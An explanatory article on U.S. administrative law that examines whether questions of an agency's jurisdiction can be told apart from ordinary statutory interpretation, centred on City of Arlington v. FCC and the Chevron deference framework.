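# Whether an agency's jurisdiction can be separated from ordinary questions of interpretation

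## Federal agencies, judicial deference and the City of Arlington case

In United States administrative law, an agency is a government body, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, telephone and wireless services. An agency has only the powers a statute gives it, so it has to interpret that statute before it can act. The questions of interpretation it faces seem to fall into two kinds. Lawyers call a question jurisdictional if it concerns whether the agency has power over a matter at all, and nonjurisdictional if it concerns how the agency uses a power it plainly has.

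Judges and scholars disagree about whether questions about an agency's jurisdiction can be distinguished from ordinary questions of interpretation. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Arlington, Texas, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission et al* (2013), called the distinction "a mirage". Others hold that it is real and that courts can identify it. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in the same case that there is a distinction, but that it is usually drawn in the wrong place. The dispute developed around a rule of judicial deference named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but the question of whether the two can be separated remains.

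### Where an agency's power comes from

An American federal agency has only the power that Congress gives it. Congress passes a statute that creates the agency, or gives a new job to an existing one, and specifies what it may do, such as write regulations, decide individual cases, issue licenses or penalize violations. This grant of power is called a delegation. In *Chevron Deference*, a primer written for Congress, Barczewski (2023) cites the Supreme Court's 1986 statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some.

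Delegations vary considerably in breadth. The Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the fairly specific job of publishing national air quality standards. Section 201(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 is much broader. It lets the FCC, which administers the Act, make whatever rules it needs "in the public interest" to put the Act into effect. This general rulemaking power is not limited to listed topics, and the Supreme Court held in 1999 that it extends even to provisions that Congress adds to the Act decades later. Regulations that an agency properly makes under such a power have the force of law, so they bind companies and cities much as the statute does.

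People harmed by a regulation can usually challenge it in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, directs judges to set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations". To apply that test, judges must interpret the statute that empowers the agency, which the agency has already interpreted itself.

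Courts have two main ways of treating an agency's interpretation of the law. On de novo review, they decide the question for themselves, and the agency's reading does not bind them. They use this approach, for example, for agencies' readings of the Constitution and of statutes that apply to all agencies. Under deference, a court accepts the agency's reasonable reading even if it would have read the statute differently. Suppose Congress requires a decision within a reasonable time, the agency sets a limit of 90 days, and the judges would have chosen 120. The limit would be 120 days on de novo review, but 90 under deference if that is a reasonable reading of the words. Under a weaker form of respect, from the 1944 case *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, the court decides the question itself but gives the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

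### The Chevron framework and Step Zero

For forty years the main rule of deference came from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1984). Congress had required states with poor air to run a permit program for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. An EPA regulation let those states treat a whole plant as one source, as though it were under a single bubble, so an owner could replace equipment without meeting the permit conditions if the plant's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group sued, and an appeals court struck down the regulation. The Supreme Court restored it and set out a two-step test.

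At step one, the court uses the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the statute's text and structure, to decide whether Congress directly addressed the precise question at issue. If Congress's answer is clear, the court goes no further and rejects any agency reading that conflicts with it.

If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court proceeds to step two and asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible. It need not be the only possible reading or the one the judges would have reached. In *Chevron* the Justices found that Congress had no specific intention about bubbles, and that the EPA's plantwide definition was a reasonable way to balance cleaner air against economic growth.

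The Court gave several reasons for this restraint. Agencies know their technical fields better than judges do, and they answer to an elected President. The reason most relevant to jurisdiction is delegation. The Court presumed that Congress implicitly gives an agency the job of filling any gaps in a statute the agency administers. Barczewski notes that even some Justices have called this presumption a legal fiction, but it is an important basis for deference. If deference follows from delegation, a court needs some way of knowing whether Congress delegated the authority.

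In *United States v. Mead Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court made explicit that the Chevron framework applies only where Congress has delegated authority to make rules with the force of law and the agency issued its interpretation in the exercise of that authority. The Customs Service had ruled by letter that the Mead Corporation's day planners were bound diaries, and so subject to a 4 percent tariff, after several years of letting them in free. The Customs letters failed the test. Forty-six offices could issue them, at a rate of some 10,000 a year, and a letter did not bind third parties. Scholars call this inquiry Step Zero because it comes before step one of Chevron. An interpretation that fails it may still receive the weaker *Skidmore* respect.

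### The dispute over wireless towers

Wireless networks need towers and antennas, and local zoning authorities have to approve the sites. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress limited those authorities by adding section 332(c)(7) to the Communications Act. Local governments may not unreasonably discriminate among competing providers, for instance, and they must put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. The lawsuit arose from the requirement that they act on an application "within a reasonable period of time", taking into account the nature and scope of the request, because Congress did not specify a number of days.

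Two other clauses in the same section complicated matters. One, the saving clause, provides that except for the limits in that paragraph, nothing in the Act "shall limit or affect the authority of a State or local government" over the siting of wireless facilities. The other lets an applicant hurt by a local decision, or by a failure to act, sue within 30 days in any court of competent jurisdiction. Congress also let people complain to the FCC about localities that regulate towers because of radio emissions, but it did not provide that option for complaints about delay.

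Companies that had bought radio spectrum at auction needed new towers to use it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Siting of Wireless Communications Facilities* (2012) explains, and they told the FCC that local approvals took too long. Their trade association, CTIA, petitioned the agency in July 2008. According to RCR Wireless' *Will tower snafus decline as shot clock looms* (2010), CTIA counted at least 3,300 pending applications, 760 of them more than a year old and 180 of those more than three years old. CTIA asked the FCC to set limits of 45 days for an antenna on an existing structure and 75 days for everything else, and to treat an application as granted once the time ran out.

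The FCC partly granted the petition in a declaratory ruling of November 2009, summarized in its *Petition for Declaratory Ruling To Clarify Provisions of Section 332(c)(7)(B)* (2009). The commissioners found that unreasonable delays were common enough to hold up wireless service. They set the reasonable period at 90 days for antennas on existing structures and 150 days for other applications, which they thought matched most existing state laws and local practice. Both limits were presumptions, so if a city missed one, the applicant could go to court, and the city could then try to show that it had needed more time. The commissioners refused to treat applications as granted when a city missed the deadline, because they read the statute as leaving remedies to the courts.

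More than sixty cities, towns and villages had filed comments, and some state and local governments objected that the FCC lacked authority to interpret the provision. They argued that Congress had meant to keep the FCC out, because the first clause preserved local authority and the second gave disputes over delay to the courts. The FCC replied that the saving clause only stops it from creating new limits on local governments, and that section 201(b) still let it clarify the limits Congress had already written.

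### The case in the courts

Two Texas cities, Arlington and San Antonio, took the objection to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which decided it in *City of Arlington, Texas, et al. v. FCC, et al* (2012). The court dismissed San Antonio's own petition because the city filed it months after a 60-day deadline that the court had no power to extend, though San Antonio had also joined the case on Arlington's side. In Arlington's challenge, the parties first disputed the standard of review. The FCC wanted deference on the extent of its own authority, while the cities argued that this question came before *Chevron* and called for de novo review.

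The Supreme Court had never settled whether courts should defer to agencies on the scope of their jurisdiction, and the appeals courts disagreed. The Third and Tenth Circuits deferred, the Seventh and Federal Circuits did not, and the First and Sixth had avoided taking a position. The Fifth Circuit followed its own precedents, which favored deference, and so applied the Chevron framework twice.

The court first asked whether the FCC had authority to adopt any time limits under this provision. The judges observed that the saving clause opens with an exception for the limits in its own paragraph, and that Congress had not settled there whether the FCC may implement those limits. The clause about lawsuits covers particular disputes between an applicant and a local government, and a court can decide such a dispute while using general guidance from the FCC. The judges therefore found the statute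 ambiguous and the FCC's view of its own authority permissible. They then turned to the 90- and 150-day limits, found "reasonable period of time" inherently ambiguous as well, and upheld the limits at step two of Chevron.

At Arlington's request, the Supreme Court agreed in October 2012 to decide only whether a court should apply *Chevron* to an agency's determination of its own jurisdiction. The choice of 90 and 150 days was no longer in dispute before the Court.

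The Supreme Court decided the case on May 20, 2013. SCOTUSblog's *City of Arlington v. FCC* lists the judgment as 6–3, but only five Justices joined the main opinion. Justice Scalia wrote it, joined by Justices Thomas, Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. It held that courts must apply the Chevron framework to an agency's reading of its own jurisdiction, because jurisdictional readings are not a separate class. Justice Breyer agreed with the result and parts of the reasoning, but he put more stress on the judge's independent duty to decide whether Congress had delegated authority to settle a statute's meaning with the force of law. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Kennedy and Alito. He would have sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide, without deference, whether the FCC had that authority over this provision.

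### Why the classification mattered

If the cities' objection raised an ordinary question of interpretation, the FCC needed only a permissible reading of an unclear clause. That standard was easy to meet. Most courts ruled for the agency once a case reached step two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chevron Deference* (2013). If jurisdictional questions were a separate class, however, courts might decide them without deference, and a judge would then have to choose the better reading of the saving clause regardless of the FCC's view.

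The evidence in this case was mixed enough that the choice between *Chevron* deference and de novo review mattered. The cities relied on the 1996 conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill. It said that the courts should have exclusive jurisdiction over all disputes under the section except those about emissions, and that the FCC should end any pending rulemaking on the preemption of local zoning authority. The Fifth Circuit thought the report was ambiguous too, because barring the FCC from imposing new limits on local authority would not necessarily bar it from giving guidance about the existing ones. Under *Chevron*, that ambiguity favored the FCC, whereas on de novo review it would not have helped either side.

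The FCC might still have won under de novo review. In his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court, Breyer treated delegation as a question for the judge and still found for the FCC. He pointed to the agency's broad rulemaking power, the open-ended wording of the time limit and the usefulness of expertise in setting one. He thought that neither of the clauses the cities relied on expressly removed the provision from the FCC's authority.

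## The argument that the line does not exist

Justice Scalia made the fullest case against the distinction, first in a separate opinion in 1988 and then in the majority opinion in *City of Arlington* twenty-five years later. In his view, there is no line, even a blurry one, because an agency that exceeds its jurisdiction and an agency that misapplies a power it has commit the same legal wrong under different descriptions.

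### The 1988 concurrence

The argument first appeared in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mississippi Power & Light Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Moore* (1988), a dispute over the costs of the Grand Gulf nuclear power plant. Four affiliated utilities shared the plant's power, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales, had divided the plant's costs among them. Mississippi's highest court then told the state's utility commission to examine whether Mississippi Power & Light had been prudent to take part in the project.

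A state cannot regulate a subject over which FERC has jurisdiction. Scalia therefore thought the case depended on whether FERC could itself judge the prudence of one utility's decision to join. The Federal Power Act makes FERC responsible for ensuring that wholesale rates, and the contracts affecting them, are just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The Act also denies FERC jurisdiction over facilities that generate electricity, except where it specifically provides otherwise.

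FERC could be described as regulating a new subject, a company's decision to help build a power plant. It could also be described as doing its usual job of deciding whether wholesale rates were fair, with the prudence of the original commitment as one of the relevant facts. Scalia found the second description reasonable. He reasoned that affiliated companies do not bargain at arm's length, so the group might in effect assign one member a bad contract, and a rate that made that member pay for it could be unfair. As for the clause about generating facilities, he thought one could reasonably say that FERC was regulating the sale of the power and not the plant.

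He concluded from this that there is "no discernible line" between an agency's exceeding its authority and its exceeding the authorized application of that authority. Almost any action can be called either one, depending on how broadly one describes the authority or the action. For example, a review of prudence applies FERC's authority if one describes that authority as "wholesale rates and whatever affects their fairness", but falls outside it if one describes it as "wholesale rates, but not decisions to build plants".

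Scalia concluded that deference on jurisdiction was both necessary and appropriate. He thought it necessary because a court cannot defer on applications and refuse to defer on authority when the same action counts as both. He thought it appropriate because Congress would expect an agency to resolve ambiguities in its own jurisdiction, within broad limits, and would not want courts to settle each one afresh. The first reason is conceptual and the second is a presumption about what legislators want, so a person could accept either and reject the other. For example, someone who thinks the line is perfectly clear might still believe that Congress wants agencies to decide on both sides of it.

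No other Justice joined the concurrence. Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justices Marshall and Blackmun, would not have deferred to FERC. According to Scalia, the dissent reasoned that agencies have no special expertise on jurisdictional issues, and that courts should not rely on an agency to balance competing policies when the result sets the limits of the agency's own power. Brennan conceded that FERC would win if deference applied, because the prudence questions were so closely tied to its ordinary work.

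### Courts and agencies compared

In his 2013 opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, Scalia also suggested that the line seems real to lawyers because they have carried it over from the law about courts, where it is real. Congress can tell federal courts which classes of cases they may hear, but it may not supervise how they decide those cases. A court can therefore have the power to decide a case and still decide it wrongly. If a federal court with proper jurisdiction misreads a contract and nobody appeals, its judgment binds the parties and they cannot litigate the matter again, an effect lawyers call res judicata. The judgment is mistaken but not ultra vires (beyond the actor's legal power).

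Agencies are in a different position, because Congress prescribes both what they may do and how they are to do it. Suppose a statute tells an agency to set "reasonable" fees for a license, and the agency sets a fee that no fair reading of the word would allow. The agency may set fees, but Congress authorized only reasonable ones, so the agency had no power to set this one. An agency that acts improperly therefore acts ultra vires, just as it does when it acts outside its jurisdiction. However a challenger frames the complaint, the court has to decide whether the statute authorized what the agency did. Scalia concluded that there was no principled basis for labeling some of these complaints jurisdictional.

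Thomas Merrill, a law professor who had filed a brief for the National Governors Association on the cities' side, objected to this step in *Step Zero After City of Arlington* (2014). The contrast shows that a court's judgment stands despite an ordinary mistake, whereas an agency's action is as invalid after an ordinary mistake as after a jurisdictional one. It does not show why the line between the two kinds of mistake should be intelligible for courts but not for agencies. Different kinds of error can have the same result, just as a contract may be unenforceable because it was signed under threat or because it was signed by a child.

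The objection is good, and it limits what the comparison can prove. Scalia wrote that the two kinds of error do not differ "insofar as the validity of agency action is concerned". The parties in *City of Arlington* were instead arguing about who should decide whether the action was valid and how much weight the FCC's own answer should get. Both sides could agree that every legal error is ultra vires and still disagree about those questions.

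One could reply for Scalia that the line is easier to find for courts because Congress usually writes the rules on which cases a court may hear separately from the law that the court applies, whereas a single sentence often gives an agency both its power and its instructions. Some statutes do separate the two for agencies. The Federal Power Act has a clause that expressly denies FERC jurisdiction over generating facilities, and the saving clause in the wireless dispute is separate from the time limit that the FCC wanted to interpret. So the comparison with courts removes one reason to expect a line but does not prove that there is none. Scalia's example of an imaginary statute does more to show that.

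### The Common Carrier Act

Scalia asked his readers to imagine two versions of a Common Carrier Act. A common carrier is a business that carries goods or messages for the public, such as a railroad or a telephone company. The first version has one section, which gives an agency "jurisdiction to prohibit" any common carrier from imposing an unreasonable condition on access to its facilities. The second version has two sections and never uses the word "jurisdiction". Section 1 directly forbids common carriers to impose such conditions, and Section 2 lets the agency make the rules needed in the public interest to carry out Section 1.

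Under the two-section version, the agency issues a rule with three parts:

1. The term "common carrier" includes internet service providers.
2. An "unreasonable condition" includes an unreasonably high price.
3. A monthly fee of more than $25 is an unreasonable condition on access to internet service.

Scalia called the agency's claim to jurisdiction here "doubly questionable", because it is doubtful whether the agency's power extends to internet companies and whether it extends to prices. These seem to be the large questions that the cities wanted courts to decide for themselves. But the cities had accepted in their brief that when Congress gives an agency power to make rules under a provision, it also gives the agency power to interpret it. On their own theory, a court would have to defer to the agency's readings of "common carrier" and "unreasonable condition".

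In the one-section version, the same two terms appear in a sentence that begins by conferring jurisdiction. They expressly define the limits of the agency's jurisdiction, so the cities' theory would seem to require de novo review. The agency would then get deference under only one of the two statutes, although under both a court must decide whether the agency may regulate internet providers and cap their prices. Scalia reasoned that if the drafter's choice of format can turn a jurisdictional question into an ordinary one, the label does not reflect any real difference between the questions.

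Scalia says less about the rule's third part, the $25 limit. He counted the extensions to internet providers and to prices as claims of jurisdiction, but not the $25 figure. A defender of the line could find some support in that, since even Scalia's example seems to contain two questions about whether the agency may act and one about how. Scalia would have to answer as he did in 1988, that if the authority is described narrowly enough, for example as a power to forbid only exorbitant fees, a $25 limit becomes a claim to power over fees that Congress left alone.

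Chief Justice Roberts answered the example in his dissent. He denied that his view, or the cities' as he understood it, would treat the two versions differently in kind. In both cases a court would first decide for itself whether Congress had given the agency authority to interpret the unclear terms, and would defer if it had. That is easy to decide for the two-section version because the second section expressly gives the agency that authority. The one-section version is harder because Scalia had supplied only one section of what was presumably a much longer statute. If the rest resembled most statutes that set up agencies, Roberts saw no reason to doubt that the agency would have the same authority and receive the same deference. He was not surprised that one version might be harder to judge, since unclear statutes are harder to interpret than clear ones.

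Scalia called this a "nonanswer" in a footnote replying to Roberts. The two statutes are identical in substance, he wrote, so any difference in outcome would be arbitrary, and if Roberts's test could produce one, the test had to be wrong.

The footnote is persuasive only if the two versions are identical in substance, which is open to question. They cover the same carriers and conditions but operate differently. Under the two-section version, a carrier breaks the law as soon as it imposes an unreasonable condition, while under the one-section version it does nothing unlawful until the agency prohibits the condition. The two-section version also expressly empowers the agency to make rules, while the other leaves open whether the agency may issue general rules or only orders in particular cases. This second difference bears on the *Mead* requirement that an agency have authority to act with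 the force of law, a requirement Scalia himself accepted.

The example is therefore a strong reply to anyone who would sort questions by whether the statute phrases them in terms of jurisdiction. It is weaker against Roberts, who proposed to look for a grant of interpretive authority, whether or not the provision mentioned jurisdiction.

### Pole attachments

Scalia followed the imaginary statute with a real case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable & Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. Gulf Power Co.* (2002). Cable television companies often rent space on electric and telephone utilities' poles to run wires to people's homes. Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that the utilities had charged monopoly rents. In 1978 Congress told the FCC to make sure that the rates and terms for "pole attachments" were just and reasonable. It defined the term to include any attachment "by a cable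 television system", and in 1996 it added attachments by providers of telecommunications service.

By then cable companies had begun to sell internet access over the same wires. The FCC said the law still covered the attachments, but a group of utilities challenged that position and won in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The statute contained two formulas for calculating rates, one for attachments used solely for cable service and one for attachments used for telecommunications services. The court held that a wire carrying both television and internet fit neither formula, and that the FCC had no authority to set any other rate.

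The Supreme Court reversed. Kennedy reasoned that the definition depends on who attaches the wire. If a cable company adds internet access to a wire that already carries television, the wire is still an attachment by a cable television system. The two formulas covered only some of the attachments within the Act, and the FCC could set a reasonable rate for the rest without a formula.

Scalia thought the case showed that the same dispute could be described either as one about jurisdiction, over whether the FCC's power extends to wires that carry internet service, or as one about applying a power the FCC plainly had, over whether such a wire is a "pole attachment". Either way, the court has to interpret the same definition, and the answer is the same. More generally, he observed that every new application of a broad statutory term can be recast as a doubtful extension of jurisdiction. When one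 brief defined jurisdictional questions as those about the "who, what, where, and when" of regulatory power, he answered that ordinary interpretation settles those matters too, for instance when an agency decides who counts as an "outside salesman".

*Gulf Power* supports him less firmly than he suggested when he wrote that the Court had held that *Chevron* applied. The Justices ruled mainly on the ground that the statute was unambiguous and that the FCC had read it correctly. They turned to *Chevron* only as a fallback, in case anyone thought the text ambiguous. The decision is consistent with deference on jurisdiction but did not depend on it.

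Kennedy also used the vocabulary that Scalia later called an empty distraction. He said the FCC first decided that it had jurisdiction over the mixed attachments and then had to set a rate for them. The Justices disagreed partly about how those two steps fit together. According to Multichannel News' *Supremes Back Cable On Pole Attachments*, Justice Thomas thought the Court should not have backed the FCC until it had classified cable internet service as a cable service, a telecommunications service or neither. If it was neither, the FCC would have had to show that it could rely on its general power over rates. The majority let the FCC leave the classification open. So even in the case that Scalia chose to show that the difference is empty, judges could speak of power first and method second and be understood. Scalia could answer that the words are a convenient way of ordering the work and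 imply nothing about the standard of review.

### The jurisdictional card

Scalia also objected to the consequences of using the distinction. If courts refused to defer on jurisdictional questions, he predicted, skilled challengers "would play the 'jurisdictional' card in every case". Some judges would be misled by the label, and others would welcome the chance to make policy by choosing the meaning of unclear statutes themselves. Over time, decisions that depend on competing policies would pass from agencies to federal courts. He believed that some advocates of the distinction wanted this result and that their real target was *Chevron* itself.

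This practical claim and the conceptual one can each be true without the other. Challengers could exploit a real line if its edges were uncertain and they gained from having a question labeled jurisdictional. An unreal line would do little harm if nobody gained by invoking it. The practical claim also depends on *Chevron* in a way that the conceptual one does not, because if courts never deferred to agencies, challengers would have no reason to call a question jurisdictional.

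Scalia predicted that challengers would label every dispute with an agency jurisdictional, and for evidence he cited one recent appeals court case, *Cellco Partnership v. FCC* (2012). The incentive is plausible, given how often agencies won once a court reached step two. It is less certain that judges would fall for the tactic. Lawyers have similar reasons to dispute a court's own jurisdiction, and often do, but Scalia still thought the limits of that jurisdiction were real. Roberts agreed that judges might take over policy choices that belong to the executive, and considered this a legitimate concern. But he thought courts also have a duty to keep agencies within the power Congress gave them.

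Scalia also responded to critics who said that deference on jurisdiction lets an agency decide how much power it has. He replied that courts should guard against this by strictly enforcing statutory limits in every case. An agency may not cross a clear line drawn by Congress, and where the line is ambiguous, it may go only as far as the ambiguity fairly allows. This protects people against an agency that defies a clear limit, but it does less for someone who thinks an agency should not get the benefit of the doubt about its own power, because that concern is about the unclear cases.

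### Breyer's agreement

Justice Breyer wrote separately but agreed that the distinction between jurisdictional and other interpretations does not exist in this context, bringing the number of Justices who held that view to six. The three dissenters also did not defend the line in the form Scalia attacked. Roberts wrote that drawing a line between big, important interpretations and humdrum ones "may well be difficult", and that he did not think the cities needed one.

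Breyer agreed, with a qualification. He thought that courts normally ask whether the agency stayed within its statutory bounds, which are often hard to find. In his view, an ambiguity in the statute is a sign that Congress meant the agency to resolve it, but not always a conclusive one. Judges should also consider factors such as whether the question is a minor matter of detail, whether it calls for the agency's expertise, how long the agency has studied it, and how far the subject lies from the agency's ordinary duties.

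That factor is slightly at odds with calling the line a mirage. A judge who gives an agency less deference because a subject is remote from its usual work has much the same worry as a judge who calls the question jurisdictional. But Breyer treated remoteness as a matter of degree, to be weighed with other evidence, and did not use it to sort questions into two classes. One can accept Scalia's claim that there is no sharp boundary and still think some assertions of power deserve more suspicion than others.

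### Sunstein's change of position

The administrative law scholar Cass Sunstein at first opposed deference to agencies on the extent of their own jurisdiction, but later came to favor it. In *Law and Administration After Chevron* (1990), he thought that courts should probably not defer on such questions. He argued that deference depends on what Congress wants, and that Congress would be unlikely to want agencies to settle the limits of their own powers, because they would be judges in their own cause and open to bias.

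By 2006 Sunstein had reversed his position. *Chevron Step Zero* examined two groups of Supreme Court decisions that seemed to be narrowing *Chevron*. One group suggested that the framework might not apply when an agency had acted without formal procedures, and the other that it might not apply to large-scale questions about an agency's authority. Sunstein thought that both developments made judicial review more complicated than necessary and would harm regulation. He wanted courts to read *Chevron* broadly, and he argued that the case for deference is stronger when a major question about a statute's structure is at stake.

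Sunstein relied on two of the grounds for *Chevron*, expertise and political accountability. Deciding whether a regulatory program should cover a whole industry takes more technical knowledge and political judgment than deciding a detail of the program. He argued that if these grounds justify deferring to the agency on the detail, they justify deferring on the large question even more. He also thought that large and small questions differ only in degree, so an exception for large ones would leave courts arguing over where the boundary lies before they interpreted the statute.

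Sunstein's later argument overlaps with Scalia's but does not depend on it. Scalia held that courts cannot separate jurisdictional questions from the rest. Sunstein's main point would hold even if they could, because he thought an agency's judgment is most useful on the questions people want to set apart. In his 1988 concurrence, Scalia called deference both necessary and appropriate, and Sunstein's point is closer to the second claim.

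Unlike the conceptual argument, this one is also open to the objection that major questions and jurisdictional questions are not always the same. Whether the FCC could interpret "a reasonable period of time" was a question about its power, but hardly one about the structure of the whole Communications Act. Expertise also does not remove the bias that worried Sunstein in 1990, since an agency that knows its field better than anyone may still have an interest in reading its own powers broadly. Courts are not neutral either, as Scalia pointed out, because judges who decline to defer keep the decision for themselves.

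## The argument that the line exists and courts can find it

Defenders of a separate class of jurisdictional questions have to show both that judges can recognize these questions and that they should answer them without deference. These claims are independent, because a question can be easy to recognize as jurisdictional and still deserve the same treatment as any other. Most defenders have put more effort into recognition, since Scalia's main objection was that nobody could draw the line.

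### Brennan's dissent

Justice Brennan offered a test in his dissent in *Mississippi Power*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 case about the Grand Gulf nuclear plant. He would have refused deference whenever an agency interpreted a statute "designed to confine the scope of its jurisdiction". He wrote that the Court had deferred only on statutes that Congress had entrusted an agency to administer, and that agencies do not "administer" the statutes that confine them. On this view, FERC administers the rule that wholesale rates must be fair, because it applies that rule when it sets rates, but it merely has to obey a clause that bars it from regulating a subject.

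Brennan also argued that the usual reasons for deference do not apply to statutes that confine an agency's jurisdiction. When an agency weighs cleaner air against economic growth, it is balancing policies that Congress entrusted to it. Congress did not entrust it with the policy of limiting its own power, which may conflict with its interest in expanding. A court also cannot presume that Congress left gaps in such a statute for the agency to fill, since the limit itself shows that Congress did not want the agency to define its own power. He thought deference especially inappropriate where the limit protects another regulator. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale sales of electricity and leaves retail sales to the states, and Congress could hardly have wanted courts to defer to one side's account of the boundary.

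Brennan then separated two questions that FERC had treated as one. He argued that FERC could decide whether the group of utilities had built the plant prudently, because that affected the wholesale price, while a state could decide whether one utility had been prudent to commit itself to buying the power. He imagined a utility that already has a cheap source of electricity and joins others in building a medium-cost plant. Even if the group wastes nothing in building it, the purchase is a bad one for that utility. Brennan admitted that the two questions overlap, but his example shows that they can have different answers. This is a good reply to Scalia, who had described the review of prudence as just part of setting fair wholesale rates.

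His test is harder to apply to statutes in general, because the same words often both give an agency power and limit it. A grant of power over wholesale sales, for example, also limits the agency to wholesale sales. The test is easiest to use where Congress wrote the limit as a separate clause, but there it is open to Scalia's later objection that the drafter's choice of format should not decide who interprets the law.

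Brennan also claimed that the Court had never deferred on a statute of this kind. Scalia disagreed and cited a 1985 case about a clause that forbade the EPA to "modify any requirement" for certain toxic pollutants. The Court had accepted the EPA's view that it could still grant variances. Brennan could have answered that this clause limited how the EPA treated pollutants it plainly regulated, though this assumes that judges can already tell limits on jurisdiction from other limits.

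### Distance from the agency's core work

In *Controlling Chevron-Based Delegations*, Gellhorn and Verkuil (1999) thought Scalia was clearly right that an agency may sometimes interpret the scope of its own authority. Otherwise, they argued, *Chevron* would apply to almost nothing, since even the choice in that case between single smokestacks and whole plants was ultimately about the scope of the EPA's authority. But they objected that Scalia treated all jurisdictional questions alike. They wanted courts to defer to an agency on questions about its core work and to decide for themselves "peripheral" questions about territory outside that work.

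Under their approach, a court first identifies the agency's primary assignment from the statute's structure, its legislative history and the practical effect of extending the agency's power. The court then considers how far the new subject lies from that assignment, how important the question is, and whether Congress has given the subject to another agency. For example, they thought Congress would probably want courts to defer to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether it could require allergy warnings on food labels. They opposed deference on whether the FDA could regulate cigarette marketing, a power it claimed in 1995 after long accepting that it had such power only if sellers made health claims. (Gellhorn disclosed that he had advised the tobacco industry on these issues.) An agency could still win a peripheral case, but it would have to show that Congress had authorized the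 action.

These factors sometimes conflict. The Federal Home Loan Bank Act defined "State" to include the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The board that ran the program proposed to add American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands so that lenders there could join. This was plainly a question about where an agency's power extends, and Gellhorn and Verkuil opposed deference on it, but they admitted that little depended on the answer. A decision's importance may be a reason to doubt that Congress delegated it, but does not make it jurisdictional.

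Distance is also a matter of degree, and the authors acknowledged that peripheral questions are "not always readily distinguishable" from others. Justice Breyer, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Arlington* decision, cited their article when he listed distance as one of several relevant factors, and he still found for the FCC. Another judge could apply the same factors, give more weight to zoning being local business, and find for the cities.

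The Supreme Court resolved the tobacco dispute in 2000 without any special rule for peripheral questions. It applied the Chevron framework and held that Congress had precluded the FDA from regulating tobacco products. That would have satisfied Gellhorn and Verkuil, who had written that the rule of deference would not need to change if courts could resolve their concerns at Chevron's step one. But the decision also supports Scalia's view that courts can stop an agency from overreaching without first classifying the question.

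### Who, what, where and when

The International Municipal Lawyers Association and other local government groups, which supported the cities in *City of Arlington*, proposed a simpler test in their brief to the Supreme Court. They defined jurisdiction as the "who, what, where, and when of regulatory power", meaning which persons, activities and subjects an agency may regulate, and under what conditions. Courts would decide these questions for themselves but defer to the agency on "how" it carries out a program, which the groups classified as the exercise of jurisdiction.

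They illustrated the difference by comparing the wireless dispute with *Chevron*. Nobody in *Chevron* doubted that the EPA could regulate permits for stationary sources of pollution, and the parties disagreed only about how it had defined "stationary source." In the wireless case, the cities denied that the FCC could make any rule about local zoning decisions under this section. The International Municipal Lawyers Association added that the FCC had found the line easy to draw, since its commissioners had explained their authority in one part of the ruling and addressed the merits of the time limits in another.

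Scalia replied that agencies answer the same four questions whenever they apply ordinary statutory terms, and he gave an example of each:

- Who counts as an "outside salesman"?
- What counts as a "pole attachment"?
- Where do the "waters of the United States" stop?
- By when must a Medicare provider dispute a payment decision to keep its right to an administrative appeal?

A lawyer could present any of these as a dispute about the reach of an agency's power, and the Supreme Court had applied the Chevron framework to all of them.

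The reply is convincing, and it also undermines the groups' own example. *Chevron* itself raised a "what" question, because whether a "stationary source" is one smokestack or a whole plant determines what needs a permit. The groups had a similar problem with another part of the FCC's ruling, which held that a city may not refuse a tower solely because another carrier already serves the area. They treated this as a matter of substance, although it determines which local decisions federal law forbids.

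If the groups had accepted that all of these questions are jurisdictional, courts would have stopped deferring on a large share of the questions that *Chevron* had covered, including the one in *Chevron* itself. The groups could instead have limited jurisdictional questions to disputes about whether an agency may interpret a provision at all. That limit would fit the wireless case, but the four words would no longer help a judge identify which questions are jurisdictional.

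Arlington and San Antonio did not need such a broad definition. They had conceded that an agency may interpret any provision it has the power to make rules under, so they would have allowed deference on some of the "who" questions that their allies wanted judges to decide, such as who is a common carrier.

### Hard cases and clear ones

The law professors Nathan Sales and Jonathan Adler defended the line differently in *The Rest Is Silence* (2009). They thought that Scalia's case against it depended on an "empirical thread", the claim that judges would find it impossible, or prohibitively difficult, to recognize a jurisdictional question. Such a claim can be tested against actual disputes, and Sales and Adler identified categories of cases that they thought courts would find "quite easy" to classify. They also suggested signs that a question may be jurisdictional, such as an agency suddenly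 doing something it used to think it had no legal power to do.

A record of consistent classification answers only part of Scalia's argument. It would count against his 1988 claim that there was no "discernible" line if he meant that judges would be unable to see one. But he also wrote that to exceed an authorized application of authority is to exceed authority. Judges could agree on how to sort cases even if the two groups did not differ in any way that affected whether the agency had acted lawfully, so no record of easy cases could disprove this second claim.

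Business and farm groups that supported the cities made a related argument to the Supreme Court. They said that the possibility of hard cases does not justify deference in clear ones, and that the wireless dispute was clear because it concerned whether the FCC could interpret the provision at all. The general point is sound. Courts often struggle to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, but nobody concludes that the distinction does not exist. This point does not refute Scalia, though, because he thought that even the apparently clear cases could be redescribed.

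The groups also pointed out that federal courts already distinguish statutory requirements that limit the courts' own jurisdiction from those that do not. Judges look at a requirement's text, its place in the statute, and how courts have treated similar requirements. But the groups admitted that agencies would need a different presumption. Courts treat a requirement as nonjurisdictional when the statute is unclear, and applying that presumption to agencies would have made courts defer in the unclear cases that the groups wanted judges to decide.

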